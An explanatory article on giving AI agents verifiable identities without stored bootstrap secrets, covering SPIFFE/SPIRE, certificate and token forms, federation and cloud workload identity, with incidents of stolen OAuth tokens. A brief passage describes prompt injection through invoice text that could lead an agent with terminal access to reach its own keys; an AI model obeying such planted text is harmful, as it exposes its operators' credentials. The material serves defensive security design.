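# Verifiable identity for AI agents without bootstrap secrets

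## What is the first-secret problem, and why do AI agents have it?

Programs constantly send requests to other programs. For example, a shop's website requests a price from a database, and a payroll system requests a transfer from a bank. The receiving program needs to identify the sender, usually by a shared secret such as a password or an API key, which is a long random string that a service issues and the caller sends with each request. The program sending the request is a workload, the engineering term for any running software that can have its own identity, such as a process, a container or a cloud function. An AI agent is a workload that repeatedly queries a language model and calls tools until a task ends.

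A program that logs in with a secret has to get that secret from somewhere. If it must log in to fetch the secret, it needs an earlier secret, and so on back to a credential that somebody simply gave it. That credential is the first secret, or "secret zero". The first-secret problem is how to give a program this credential, or how to do without it, when a thief can copy anything stored on a disk.

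Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice that arrives in a mailbox, looks up the matching purchase order in a database and, if the goods and amounts agree, asks the company's payment service to send the money. The agent needs access to all three systems, and the obvious way to provide that access is to give the agent a key for each.

### A vault needs a key too

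*Solving the Bottom Turtle* (Feldman, Fox and colleagues, 2020) reviews the ways to supply a secret such as the payment key and finds problems with all of them. Keys in source code often end up in public repositories. A key inside a machine image (the template from which a cloud platform starts new machines) leaks if the image does. An operator can type the key in at each deployment, but this becomes impractical when the platform starts and stops copies automatically.

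So companies put their keys in a vault, a separate service that stores secrets and provides them on request. The invoice agent now fetches its payment key from the vault at startup instead of keeping it on disk. But the vault must release the key only to authorized callers, so the agent needs a credential for the vault, and somebody has to store that too. Encrypting the credential only creates a decryption key to protect. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* traces a typical chain: the database password is in the vault, a token opens the vault, the build system delivers the token, and the build system logs in with a password.

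A vault is still worth using because one guarded store is easier to watch than a thousand configuration files, and it makes keys easier to change. But it doesn't protect the credential that opens the vault, which tends to be the least secure of all. According to SPIFFE, that credential is long-lived because people are afraid to change it, works for anyone who reads the file containing it, and is delivered by humans or provisioning scripts. The fear is reasonable because, as Feldman and colleagues note, every service using a shared secret must switch at the same time, and missing one can cause an outage.

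One way to avoid needing a first secret is to have the hardware or the cloud provider attest to the workload, which then receives an identity without presenting a credential. SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, grew out of this idea.

### Authentication and authorisation

An API key combines two separate checks, one of who the caller is and one of what it may do. When a request reaches the payment service under the name "invoice agent, production", that name is an identification, which is only a claim. Authentication checks whether the claim is true. Authorisation determines what the caller may then do. For example, the invoice agent may request payment against an approved order but may not change a supplier's bank account.

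Authentication and authorisation fail in different ways. If a thief copies the agent's key and uses it to request a payment, authentication fails because the service mistakes the thief for the agent. If the genuine agent requests payment of a forged invoice, authentication succeeds but the money is still lost. Better proof of identity wouldn't prevent the second failure, but tighter authorisation might, for instance a rule that the payment service pays only accounts already on file.

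An API key tells the payment service only that the caller holds a permitted string, not which program is calling. *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a survey for the security company Astrix (Skverer, 2025), describes such a key as giving direct access while having no direct relation to an identity. If two agents and a developer's test script share one key, the log shows a single caller, and cutting off the script also cuts off the agents.

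### Bearer and key-bound credentials

The alternatives to shared secrets use public-key signatures. A program generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps and a public key that it can show to anyone. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key. A program can therefore prove that it holds the private key without revealing it. For example, the payment service sends the agent a fresh random number, the agent signs it, and the service checks the signature. An eavesdropper can't reuse that signature later because the service will send a different number next time.

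The service still has to know whose public key it is looking at. It can learn this from a certificate, a short document that ties a name to a public key until an expiry date and is signed by an authority the service already trusts. A signed token is a similar document that lists claims, typically who the holder is, who issued the token, which service should accept it and when it expires. The most common format is the JSON Web Token, or JWT. A service that knows the issuer's public key can check such a token without contacting the issuer.

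An ordinary signed token is a bearer credential, meaning it works for anyone who holds it, like a password or an API key. The signature shows that the issuer wrote the token and that nobody has altered it since, but not who is presenting it. A key-bound credential works only with proof that the presenter holds the matching private key, so a thief who finds one in a log file cannot use it without that key. Certificates normally work this way, and tokens can too if the issuer includes a fingerprint of the holder's public key in them.

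Even with binding, an attacker who can run code where the agent runs may be able to copy the private key along with the token. If special hardware prevents copying, the attacker can still use the key to sign things for as long as the break-in lasts. Binding also changes the first-secret problem without removing it. The invoice agent can generate its own key pair at startup, so nobody has to deliver a secret to it, but somebody must then vouch that the new public key belongs to the invoice agent and not to an impostor.

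### Stolen tokens: Klue and Drift

A theft in June 2026 shows what bearer credentials mean in practice. Klue, which sells intelligence about competitors to sales teams, connected its product to its customers' other systems through OAuth. The *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, describes OAuth as a framework that lets users give an outside application access to their data without sharing their login. The application gets an access token, which usually expires soon, and often a refresh token, which lasts longer and is used to get new access tokens. Klue held such tokens for many customers.

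According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), on June 11 an attacker used a stolen personal access token for GitHub, the code-hosting site, to insert code into Klue's integration service. The code collected Klue's customers' OAuth tokens, including those for Salesforce, where companies keep their customer records. Salesforce noticed and warned Klue the next day, but the attacker had already copied customer data in bulk. FINRA lists more than a dozen organisations that confirmed they were affected, several of them security companies, including the password manager LastPass.

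CrowdStrike investigated but could not establish how the attacker got the GitHub token. Datadog Security Labs, citing the security firm Huntress, reports that the attacker got in with a dormant credential that Klue had created for a prototype and never retired. Klue's own summary does not mention this.

Microsoft (2026) examined a year of such thefts from Salesforce customers and found that the intruders' activity was often indistinguishable from normal integration traffic and did not set off the usual sign-in alarms. This is as one would expect, because the tokens were genuine and the receiving service had no further check to make. Binding the tokens to keys would have prevented their use elsewhere, but only if the code that the attacker planted inside the service could not reach the private keys. Klue has since blocked personal access tokens across its GitHub organisation and moved its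 workflows to alternatives that include credentials that expire automatically.

In an earlier and much larger theft, in August 2025, an attacker used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft, to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts over at least ten days. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) judged in Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. The attacker searched the exported data for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Support tickets and customer notes often contain such secrets. When a system uses one secret to protect another, an attacker who steals the first can use it to reach the next.

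### The parts of an agent

The word "agent" can cover several things. In the invoice example, the language model reads the text of an invoice and proposes a next step, such as looking up order 4471. A program around the model runs in a loop, sending the model its input, carrying out the step it proposes and feeding back the result. The tools connect the agent to outside systems, where they read mail, query orders and request payments. The agent also works for someone or something, perhaps a clerk in the accounts department or another system that starts it every night. Deciding which of these an identity should name is difficult, and it is a large part of the work on AIMS, the model for agent identity that an Internet Engineering Task Force working group adopted in 2026.

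The model produces text and doesn't need to see the keys, which are usually stored with the tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to give AI applications a common way to connect to outside services. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* describes an MCP server as a lightweight intermediary between the AI application and a data source, which often has to pass a secret to that source. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many outside services do not support OAuth, so the user supplies a long-term API key. The application typically keeps the key in a configuration file and passes it to the server on the command line or in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Trail of Bits found this pattern in the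 official servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database.

Ordinary programs have kept keys in environment variables for years, and attackers still find them there. On November 1, 2026, Allam (2026) reported in *Security Disclosure* that an attacker had read the environment variables of some customers of Trigger.dev, a service that runs background tasks for developers. Storing keys this way is more dangerous with agents.

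AI agents have the first-secret problem partly because many copies can run at once. At the end of the month, a company may run two hundred copies of its invoice agent for an hour and then none. Nobody will issue two hundred keys by hand, so the copies share one, and the company can no longer shut out a single misbehaving copy without shutting out the rest.

Agents also read text written by outsiders, such as invoices. Conventional software copies the amount from an invoice into a field and ignores the rest, but a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, so a sentence in the invoice may redirect it. This attack is known as prompt injection. Many agents can also run code, and GitGuardian (2026), a company that scans for leaked keys, points to their growing access to terminals, files, environment variables and credential stores on developers' machines. The company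 counted 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 machines caught up in a supply-chain attack called Shai-Hulud 2, although 59% of those machines were automated build systems, not personal computers. If an agent can open a terminal, someone who writes hostile text for it to read may be able to reach the agent's own keys.

Finally, agents act on behalf of people. If the clerk and the finance director both use the invoice agent, and it has one static key, their requests reach the payment service with the same identity and the same powers. OAuth can distinguish the two users, but as Skverer notes, the server may then have to manage different tokens for different users, which is more work than pasting in a key.

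### How common static keys are

Skverer found 5,205 GitHub repositories that appeared to contain MCP servers and had a language model classify their README files. About 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% used static credentials (API keys or personal access tokens), and about 8.5% used OAuth. Of the API keys, 79% were passed through environment variables.

About 30% of the repositories were not real servers, so the sample contains fewer than 4,000 servers rather than the 5,200 in the headline. It also leans towards popular projects. A README shows what the developer recommends, and a company may well do something safer. Astrix also sells a product for managing agents' credentials. The model classified 26.4% of servers as "unknown", but even if all of them used OAuth, OAuth's share would be only about 35%, well below that of static keys. The figures date from October 2025, and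 the balance may have shifted since.

Along with the survey, Astrix released a free tool that keeps a server's key out of the configuration file by fetching it from a vault at startup and placing it in an environment variable. But the tool must still log in to the vault, and that login requires a first secret.

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. MCP configuration files accounted for 24,008 distinct secrets, of which GitGuardian could confirm 2,117 as valid. It partly blames popular setup guides, whose instructions often include pasting the key directly into the file. Leaked keys also tend to stay usable. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

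## How can a program prove what it is without holding a secret?

Attestation means checking evidence about a machine or program before trusting it, using a source other than the program itself. When the invoice agent starts, the operating system records which user account it runs under, and the platform that launched its container records which image it used. A service that can query both doesn't need the agent to present anything, so nobody has to give the agent a first secret.

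Several large companies built systems on this idea before there was a standard. According to Feldman and colleagues, Google gave its programs identities through a system now called ALTS, and Netflix used cloud interfaces to check which machine image a server was running. In 2016 Joe Beda, a founding engineer of Kubernetes (a widely used system for running containers on many machines), called for a common solution. The result was SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone.

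SPIFFE is a set of specifications for naming workloads and proving those names. Its reference implementation, SPIRE, consists of a central server, which keeps a list of known workloads and signs their identity documents, and a helper program, which runs on every machine that hosts those workloads. SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an "agent". The helper only identifies the programs on its machine and contains no language model, though one of those programs may be an AI agent.

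### Registering the invoice agent

Before the invoice agent first runs, an operator tells the SPIRE server how to recognise it. Each registration entry has three parts, according to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*. For the invoice agent they might look like this:

| Part | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE ID | `spiffe://prod.example.com/finance/invoice-agent` | The name the workload will receive |
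| Selectors | `k8s:ns:finance` and `k8s:sa:invoice-agent` | The properties it must have |
| Parent ID | `spiffe://prod.example.com/machines/finance` | The machines where it may run |

In the SPIFFE ID, `prod.example.com` is the trust domain, the set of workloads that get their identities from one authority. The company chooses the rest of the name. Feldman and colleagues advise against putting permissions in it, such as a payment limit, and recommend keeping these in a separate database.

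Selectors are properties that the helper can observe from outside the workload. The example uses the Kubernetes namespace (a named section of a cluster) and the service account (which the operator assigns to a container). Other selectors include the Unix user, the Docker image and the path of the program file. A workload must match every selector in the entry to get the name. The parent ID here refers to a group of machines that the operator has defined in another entry, such as all Amazon machines tagged "finance".

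How much the identity proves depends on the selectors. Feldman and colleagues warn that a selector is insecure if the workload can change its value. A selector can also be too broad. With the entry above, any process in a container running under the invoice agent's service account qualifies, including a shell that the AI agent opens. Adding a fingerprint of the container image would tie the name to one build, but every release would then need a new registration. A fingerprint of the program file may not help much for an agent written in Python, because that file is the Python interpreter. None of these selectors covers the agent's instructions or the intent behind its next step, and Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung observe in *AI Identity* (2026) that current mechanisms authenticate the container and not its content.

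### The machine proves itself first

The SPIRE server must not give the invoice agent's identity to just any machine that requests it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a machine in Amazon's cloud proves itself:

1. The helper starts and fetches a document about the machine, signed by Amazon.
2. It sends the document to the SPIRE server over an encrypted connection.
3. The server checks the document with Amazon and looks up further facts, such as the machine's tags.
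4. The server issues the helper an identity of its own, which the helper uses in all later contact.
5. The helper downloads the registration entries for its machine. If the machine has the "finance" tag, the invoice agent's entry is among them.

The helper also needs to know that it has reached the real server. Usually an operator first copies a trust bundle, a file of the trust domain's public keys, onto the machine. Anyone may read the file, but an attacker who could replace it could make the helper accept a false server. The helper can instead download the bundle from a web address that has an ordinary web certificate. A third setting skips the check. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* describes it as an option for testing and warns that it would let an attacker who intercepts the connection take control of the SPIRE infrastructure.

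Cloud-signed documents let a new machine prove its identity without any preparation. SPIRE accepts them from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. However, the company has to trust the cloud provider, and the evidence can sometimes do harm if someone intercepts it. For example, the token from Microsoft's Azure is addressed by default to Azure's own resource-management service. SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE* recommends choosing a narrower address.

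In a Kubernetes cluster, the helper can present a token that the cluster created and delivered to it, and the SPIRE server checks with the cluster whether the token is genuine. The server can therefore run outside the cluster and serve several clusters. The token is a bearer credential, but no operator has to create or deliver it. In this case the company trusts whoever runs the cluster.

A company's own data centre may have no platform that can confirm a machine's identity. The machine can instead use a TPM, a security chip that holds a private key nobody can copy off it. The SPIRE server sends a challenge that only that chip can answer. SPIRE's built-in version of this method requires someone to put a certificate on each chip beforehand.

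The simplest method is a join token, a string that the SPIRE server generates and an operator passes to the helper when it first starts. The token is still a secret, described in SPIFFE's documentation as a pre-shared key, and a person or script has to deliver it. It is much safer than an ordinary API key because it works only once and, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*, expires after ten minutes by default. A copy left in a setup script is soon useless, but a thief who uses the token before the real helper does can enrol their own machine. SPIRE can also accept a certificate that is already on the machine, but someone has to put it there first.

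### The program presents nothing

When the invoice agent starts in its container, it connects to the helper through a local socket, a channel that exists only inside the machine, to get its identity. This interface, called the Workload API, requires no password or token. In SPIFFE's specification, the message that requests a certificate has no fields, so a caller cannot claim a name.

The helper queries the kernel, the core of the operating system, for the process at the other end of the connection and gets a process number from the kernel's own records. It passes this number to its plugins, one of which looks up the process through the Kubernetes software on the same machine. The lookup shows that the process belongs to a container in the `finance` namespace, running under the `invoice-agent` account. Both selectors match, so the helper returns the SVID (the document that proves the SPIFFE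 ID), its private key and the trust bundle for checking other workloads. Another program on the machine could send the same empty request, but the kernel would report a different process, and the helper would refuse the request or return a different identity.

The helper usually has the SVID ready before the call. When it starts, it generates a key pair for each workload registered to its machine and sends the server a certificate signing request for each one. The server therefore never receives the invoice agent's private key, although the helper keeps a copy in memory with the signed certificate.

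At the end of the month, two hundred copies of the invoice agent can start on a dozen machines and go through these steps without anyone issuing a key for each. However, they all receive the same SPIFFE ID, and copies on one machine can receive the same certificate. To shut out one misbehaving copy, the company would have to stop it directly or register the copies under separate names.

### Lifetimes and renewal

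By default, a SPIRE certificate lasts one hour, and the helper replaces it halfway through. If the invoice agent's certificate was issued at 09:00, the helper gets a new one at about 09:30 and sends it to the agent over their open connection, before the old one expires at 10:00. No other service has to change anything at the same time, because every service checks certificates against the trust bundle and keeps no copy of the agent's key. Having to coordinate such changes is the main reason companies leave static keys unchanged for years.

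Short lifetimes also largely replace revocation. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) notes that SPIRE lets credentials expire instead of revoking them. If the operator deletes the invoice agent's registration at 09:40, the helper soon stops supplying the identity, because it checks with the server every five seconds by default. But a thief who copied the 09:30 certificate and its key could keep using them until 10:30, unless the payment service refuses for another reason.

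The drawback is that everything depends on the server. If it fails, the invoice agent has between 30 and 60 minutes before its certificate expires. Operators can configure the helper to keep more time in reserve, but the minimum setting is 24 hours, and it takes effect only if certificates last at least 36 hours. Longer-lasting certificates would also give a thief more time to use a stolen one.

### Certificates and mutual TLS

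SPIFFE's *Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone* compares an SVID to a passport, which must be hard to forge and must clearly belong to the person presenting it. SPIFFE defines three forms of SVID, which differ mostly in how well they meet the second requirement.

The usual form is an X.509 certificate, the kind websites use, with the SPIFFE ID written into it. When a browser connects to a bank over TLS, the protocol for secure connections, the bank's site presents a certificate and the browser normally doesn't. In mutual TLS, both sides do. The payment service sends its certificate to the invoice agent, which checks that a key in its trust bundle signed it, that it hasn't expired and that it names `spiffe://prod.example.com/payments/api`. The invoice agent then sends its own certificate, and the payment service makes the same checks. Each side also proves that it holds the matching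 private key, with a signature that nobody can replay on another connection.

Afterwards both sides know who is at the other end, and the connection is encrypted. SPIFFE leaves authorisation to the payment service.

Mutual TLS identifies only the two ends of one connection. Many companies place a load balancer in front of a service to spread requests across several copies of it. If the load balancer ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one, the payment service receives the load balancer's certificate instead of the invoice agent's.

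### Tokens that travel with the request

For such cases SPIFFE has the JWT-SVID, a signed token that the invoice agent attaches to its request and that can pass through a load balancer. It is a bearer credential, so a thief could use it. To limit this, SPIFFE's *JWT-SVID* requires every token to expire and to name its audience, the services that should accept it. SPIRE's tokens last five minutes by default. The order database will reject a token that names only the payment service, but if a token names both, the payment service could pass it on to the database and appear to be the invoice agent. Feldman and colleagues still consider JWT-SVIDs fundamentally vulnerable to replay and recommend certificates wherever possible.

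The newest form, the WIT-SVID, is a key-bound token. The sender must attach a proof made with the private key, and the receiver must reject any token that arrives without one. SPIFFE's *WIT-SVID* specification forbids sending the token in the part of a web request where bearer tokens normally go, so that older software doesn't accept it as one.

The protection this gives depends on what the proof covers. If the invoice agent signs only "for the payment service", an attacker who intercepts the request could change the amount or the account. If the agent also signs the amount, the account and order number 4471, the payment service can detect such changes, but only if it compares the request with the proof. An attacker could still resend the original request unchanged, so SPIFFE recommends that each proof last only a short time, ideally seconds. A receiver can also record the proofs it has seen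 and refuse repeats.

| | X.509-SVID | JWT-SVID | WIT-SVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable without the private key | No | Yes | No |
| When the workload presents it | On opening a connection | With a request | With a request, plus a proof |
| Names its audience | No | Yes | No, the proof can do so |
| Lifetime | 1 hour by default | 5 minutes by default | Typically minutes to hours |
| Status in SPIRE | Supported | Supported | Experimental, off by default |

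The WIT-SVID looks like the best fit of the three forms for an AI agent that calls many services through intermediaries, but few programs can use it yet. It builds on IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), which is still a draft. Another draft, IETF's *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (2026), describes how a program could identify itself to an OAuth server with any of the three forms instead of the stored client secret often used today.

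### How trust domains recognise each other

So far every workload has belonged to one company and one trust domain. Suppose the company's bank also runs SPIRE, under the trust domain `bank.example`, and the invoice agent needs to connect to the bank's payment gateway. Neither organisation's servers can sign identities for the other, but each can verify the other's workloads if they exchange trust bundles, which SPIFFE calls federation.

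The company's SPIRE server downloads the bank's bundle from a web address and regularly checks for changes. The operator sets the invoice agent's registration to federate with `bank.example`, and the helper then supplies the bank's bundle along with the company's own. When the gateway presents a certificate for `spiffe://bank.example/gateway`, the invoice agent checks it against the bank's bundle alone. If the agent has no bundle for that domain, it must reject the certificate. The bank does the same with the company's bundle and certificates.

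Because each bundle is valid only for its own domain, someone who stole the bank's signing key could impersonate the bank's workloads but not the company's. On the web, by contrast, a browser trusts a large pool of certificate authorities, and in general any of them can sign for any site.

The first download raises the first-secret problem again in a milder form, since the company has to know that the bundle comes from the bank. Segat describes SPIFFE's two methods for establishing this. In one, the bank serves the bundle from a site with an ordinary web certificate, so the company relies on the web's certificate authorities. In the other, the bank's server identifies itself with its own SVID, which the company can check only if it already has the bundle, so somebody must deliver the first copy by another route. That copy doesn't have to be secret, but nobody must be able to alter it on the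 way.

Segat also points out that federation requires trusting an entire domain. The company can write a rule that accepts only the gateway's SPIFFE ID, but it relies on the bank to give that ID to the right program. The company cannot inspect the program, because SPIRE's attestation works only when the helper and the workload are on the same machine. Segat proposes a design for attestation across domains, but nobody has built it yet.

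Federation also works better for partners who arrange it in advance than for AI agents that approach unfamiliar services. According to SPIFFE (2026), trust domain names have no registry and nothing guarantees that they are unique, so two organisations could both call themselves `bank.example`. An operator must obtain and correctly enter the partner's domain name, the address of its bundle and the method for checking it. The SPIFFE project wants to explore making the bundle discoverable from the domain name itself.

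### Is there really no secret?

The invoice agent does hold a secret once it is running: the private key for its certificate. The helper generates this key on the spot and replaces it within the hour, so unlike an API key, it doesn't have to be stored in a vault or pasted into a configuration file. The key can still leak while it exists, because the helper passes it to the invoice agent unencrypted over the local socket, and some software reads its key from a file. SPIFFE is now drafting a standard for delivering keys and certificates as files.

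SPIRE itself has longer-lived secrets. Its server holds the key that signs every identity in the trust domain. The key expires after 24 hours by default, but until then anyone who has it can create a certificate for any workload, including the invoice agent. The server also needs a database for its registrations, and SPIFFE recommends a dedicated one such as MySQL for production. The example settings in *Configuring SPIRE* include a username and password for this database. A company that follows them still stores a credential, but in the SPIRE server's configuration instead of the invoice agent.

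Trust also moves to the people and platforms that SPIRE relies on. The kernel and Kubernetes must report correctly which process is calling, and the cloud provider must describe the machine correctly. Feldman and colleagues assume that the hardware and its operators are trustworthy. People who can write registrations have particular power, because an employee who registers a test program under the invoice agent's SPIFFE ID gives it that agent's access to the payment service without stealing or forging anything. Anyone who can start a container under the invoice agent's service account can give it the same access.

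SPIRE therefore frees the workload from needing a secret, but the whole system still depends on one. This is a large improvement because a company can guard one signing server and review one list of registrations much more easily than it can track a static key in every program.

The improvement also extends to services that accept only static keys. Otsuka and colleagues report that version 1.21 of Vault, HashiCorp's widely used secrets store, accepts SVIDs for login. The invoice agent can present its certificate to Vault and receive the key for an outside service, so nobody has to store a credential for Vault itself. Once the agent has that key, it is as easy to misuse as before. Otsuka and colleagues also cite the payments company Block, which runs SPIFFE with OAuth in production, as early evidence that the approach is practical.

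### A lowest layer that repairs itself

*The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself*, a 2026 article from SPIFFE, addresses the secrets and dependencies that SPIRE relies on. Operators usually keep SPIRE available by running several servers that share a clustered database, but according to the article, the database's own connections need certificates, which must come from another authority that people manage by hand. Relying on a cloud provider to identify machines has a similar drawback, because trust then ultimately depends on the provider.

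The proposed design uses two complete SPIRE servers on separate machines, each with its own signing keys and a simple database on its own disk. They share nothing over the network. *Configuring SPIRE* generally advises against that kind of database in production because it is hard to share between machines, but this design deliberately keeps its databases separate. Both servers read the same registrations from text files that the company keeps in version control.

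Every machine that runs workloads has two SPIRE helpers, one for each server, and a program called spire-ha-agent in front of them. This program merges the two servers' trust bundles, so workloads accept certificates from either, and sends each request to whichever server is working. The invoice agent uses a single Workload API.

If the second server is destroyed, the first takes over all requests. The company installs a replacement with new keys and copies the registration files to it. The replacement then uses its TPM to prove to the helpers that it is legitimate, and each workload machine uses its own TPM to prove itself to the replacement. Nobody restores an old signing key from a backup or carries a new trust bundle to every machine. If the company suspects that a key was stolen, it can shut down the affected server and rebuild it in the same way.

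The server's proof to the helpers matters most here. In an ordinary installation, helpers cannot distinguish a rebuilt server from an impostor, which an attacker could exploit. By default, SPIRE's helper does not re-establish trust without manual work. Operators can let it do so automatically after a ten-minute delay, but it then relies on whatever source of trust bundles they have configured. The design makes that source depend on evidence from hardware.

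The article lists several weaknesses. The documentation for spire-ha-agent describes it as early in development and not ready for production, although some sites use it there anyway. Someone must record each machine's TPM identity once. The two servers' settings can drift apart, and a company might run on one server for months without noticing that the other has failed. In this design, a TPM shows which machine is present but not whether its software is healthy.

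The design still has secrets that could leak, despite the article's claim that it leaves none. The signing keys are short-lived, but a thief could misuse one until the company noticed and every workload dropped it from its bundle. Two servers now have keys that can sign any name in the trust domain. The registration files don't need to be secret, but they need protection against unauthorized changes. If the people who edit them log in to the version-control system with a password or stored access token, the design depends on that credential too. The design's main achievement is easier recovery, because people no longer have to distribute trust by hand after losing a server or its keys.

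### Where the helper cannot run

All of this requires the company to control the machine where the workload runs, because the helper must be on it. According to SPIFFE's own 2026 roadmap, this excludes a growing number of environments, including cloud functions such as AWS Lambda, build services such as GitHub Actions and managed platforms for AI agents. If the company rents such a platform to run its invoice agent, it cannot install the helper or access the kernel that could identify the process.

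The SPIFFE project plans a version of the Workload API that programs can reach over a network, for platforms that cannot host the helper but already give their programs a bootstrap credential. The invoice agent could exchange that credential for a SPIFFE ID and use the same name as in the company's own data centre. The platform would then provide the evidence of what the agent is.

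## How do cloud platforms vouch for the programs they run?

When a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google starts a machine for a customer, it records whose machine it is and what the customer wants it to access. This lets it recognise the machine later without asking for a password. The provider can also sign statements about the machine's software, and other companies can check these statements. A company that relies on the provider doesn't have to run SPIRE or install a helper, but it has to accept the provider's way of telling programs apart.

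### The metadata service

Suppose the invoice agent runs on a virtual machine in Amazon's cloud and saves each paid invoice in Amazon's file storage. The operator who creates the machine attaches a role to it, which is a named set of permissions, in this case to write to the invoice archive. The agent then gets its credentials in four steps:

1. Its code, usually a library from Amazon, sends a request to the metadata service, a local address that software can reach only from inside the machine.
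2. Amazon's systems outside the virtual machine receive the request. They carry the machine's network traffic, so they can tell which machine sent it, whatever the request contains.
3. They look up the machine's role and return temporary credentials for it.
4. The library signs its storage requests with these credentials and fetches new ones before they expire.

Google and Microsoft run similar services. Google's service can also return a signed identity token. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Google Cloud* explains how a program can use that token outside Google's cloud without storing a long-lived key.

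This removes the first secret but identifies only the machine. SPIRE's helper uses the kernel to identify the calling process, but a metadata service normally doesn't. Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation* describes Google's identity token as "available to any process on the VM", provided the machine has a service account (Google's term for a non-human account). The design therefore assumes that any software able to reach the address is allowed to have the role.

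That is reasonable for a machine that runs one program whose authors decided everything it does, but it suits agents less well. A reporting tool on the same machine as the invoice agent can also write to the archive, and so can any command the agent runs in a terminal. Attackers have also tricked programs into fetching the credentials for them.

### Tokens for containers

One machine in a Kubernetes cluster may run containers for dozens of programs, so a single role for the whole machine would be too broad. Kubernetes lets each container run under its own service account. The cluster signs a token, called a projected token, that names the account. Software on the machine writes the token to a file inside the container and replaces it before it expires.

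Like a JWT-SVID, a projected token is short-lived and specifies its audience. Older Kubernetes tokens had no expiry date or specific audience, so a stolen one was about as useful to an attacker as a stolen API key.

The cloud providers exchange these tokens for temporary credentials. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) lists the services that do this on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's managed versions of Kubernetes. These services let two containers on the same machine have different cloud permissions.

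Operators still have to keep the accounts separate. Podala Narasimha recommends one service account for each agent and each class of tool server, and advises against ever using the default account, which a container gets if nobody chooses one. Containers that run model-written code should get no token, because any code in a container can usually read the token file, and the token works for whoever reads it.

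### Identity federation

The invoice agent also has to reach its language model, which typically runs on another company's servers. That company knows nothing about the service accounts in the customer's cluster, so it has traditionally issued an API key. With identity federation, the company accepts the identity the agent already has from the cluster and issues its own credential in exchange. SPIFFE federation instead lets two organisations check each other's identity documents directly, without an exchange.

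*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the draft that defines AIMS, allows such exchanges where a service can't use an agent's main credential. It calls static API keys an antipattern for agent identity.

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the procedure for the Claude API. An administrator first registers the cluster as an issuer, so that Anthropic knows where to find its public keys. The administrator also creates a service account at Anthropic for the agent and writes a rule that connects the two. After that, the exchange runs without anyone's involvement:

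1. The cluster writes a signed token into the invoice agent's container.
2. The agent's client library sends the token to Anthropic, along with the ID of the rule it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature with the cluster's public key.
4. Anthropic compares the claims in the token with the rule.
5. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token for the service account.
6. The library sends this access token with each request and repeats the exchange before it expires.

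The cluster's token might contain these claims:

| Claim | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | `k8s.example.com/prod` | The cluster that signed the token (in practice a full web address) |
| Audience (`aud`) | `model-api` | The service that should accept it |
| Subject (`sub`) | `system:serviceaccount:finance:invoice-agent` | The workload it describes |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 10:00 | When it stops working |
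| Token ID (`jti`) | `7c1e-4471` | A number that no other token has |

The verifier must check the token's issuer, audience and subject as well as its signature. The issuer must be the production cluster, because developers may be free to create an account called `invoice-agent` in a test cluster. Checking the audience stops another service that has received one of the agent's tokens from reusing it here. Only the subject distinguishes the invoice agent from everything else in the production cluster.

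Anthropic's access token lasts an hour by default, but never more than twice the time left on the token the agent presented, with a minimum of one minute. If the cluster's token has ten minutes left, the access token lasts at most twenty. By default, Anthropic also refuses to exchange a token with the same ID twice, so a copy can't be exchanged once the agent has used the original. A thief who steals the resulting access token can still use it until it expires.

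A program on an ordinary virtual machine can also take part, but on Amazon's cloud this takes an extra step. OpenAI doesn't accept the credentials from Amazon's metadata service, which are meant for Amazon's own services. According to OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for AWS*, the program must first get a signed identity token from Amazon's token service. Microsoft's *Amazon Web Services Federation* still says these machines have no native issuer of such tokens and suggests workarounds.

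### How a loose rule admits the wrong program

Anthropic lets an administrator match the subject exactly or match only its beginning, with an asterisk for the rest. The second option saves work when a company has many agents, but it can let in programs that nobody had in mind:

| Subject in the rule | Who else can use the invoice agent's account |
|---|---|
| `system:serviceaccount:finance:invoice-agent` | No other service account |
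| `system:serviceaccount:finance:invoice-agent*` | `invoice-agent-test` in the same namespace |
| `system:serviceaccount:finance:*` | Every program in the finance namespace |
| `system:serviceaccount:finance*` | Those programs, plus any in a namespace such as `finance-sandbox` |

The test program's own token is genuine, comes from the right cluster, and is addressed to the right service, so the program doesn't need to steal or forge one. The provider then logs the program's requests under the invoice agent's account.

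A loose rule is more dangerous when many customers share an issuer. GitHub Actions generally uses the same issuer address for all its customers, so a rule that checked only the issuer and audience could admit another customer's project. Anthropic requires every rule to include at least one other condition, but the administrator decides how strict it is.

OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* recommends exact matching and allows an asterisk only at the end of a value, never alone. Its sample rule for GitHub accepts any subject that begins with one repository's name, but also requires the main branch. If somebody later deleted the branch condition, a workflow on an experimental branch could get the same credential as the production one. OpenAI also rejects an exchange if more than one rule matches and never combines permissions from different rules.

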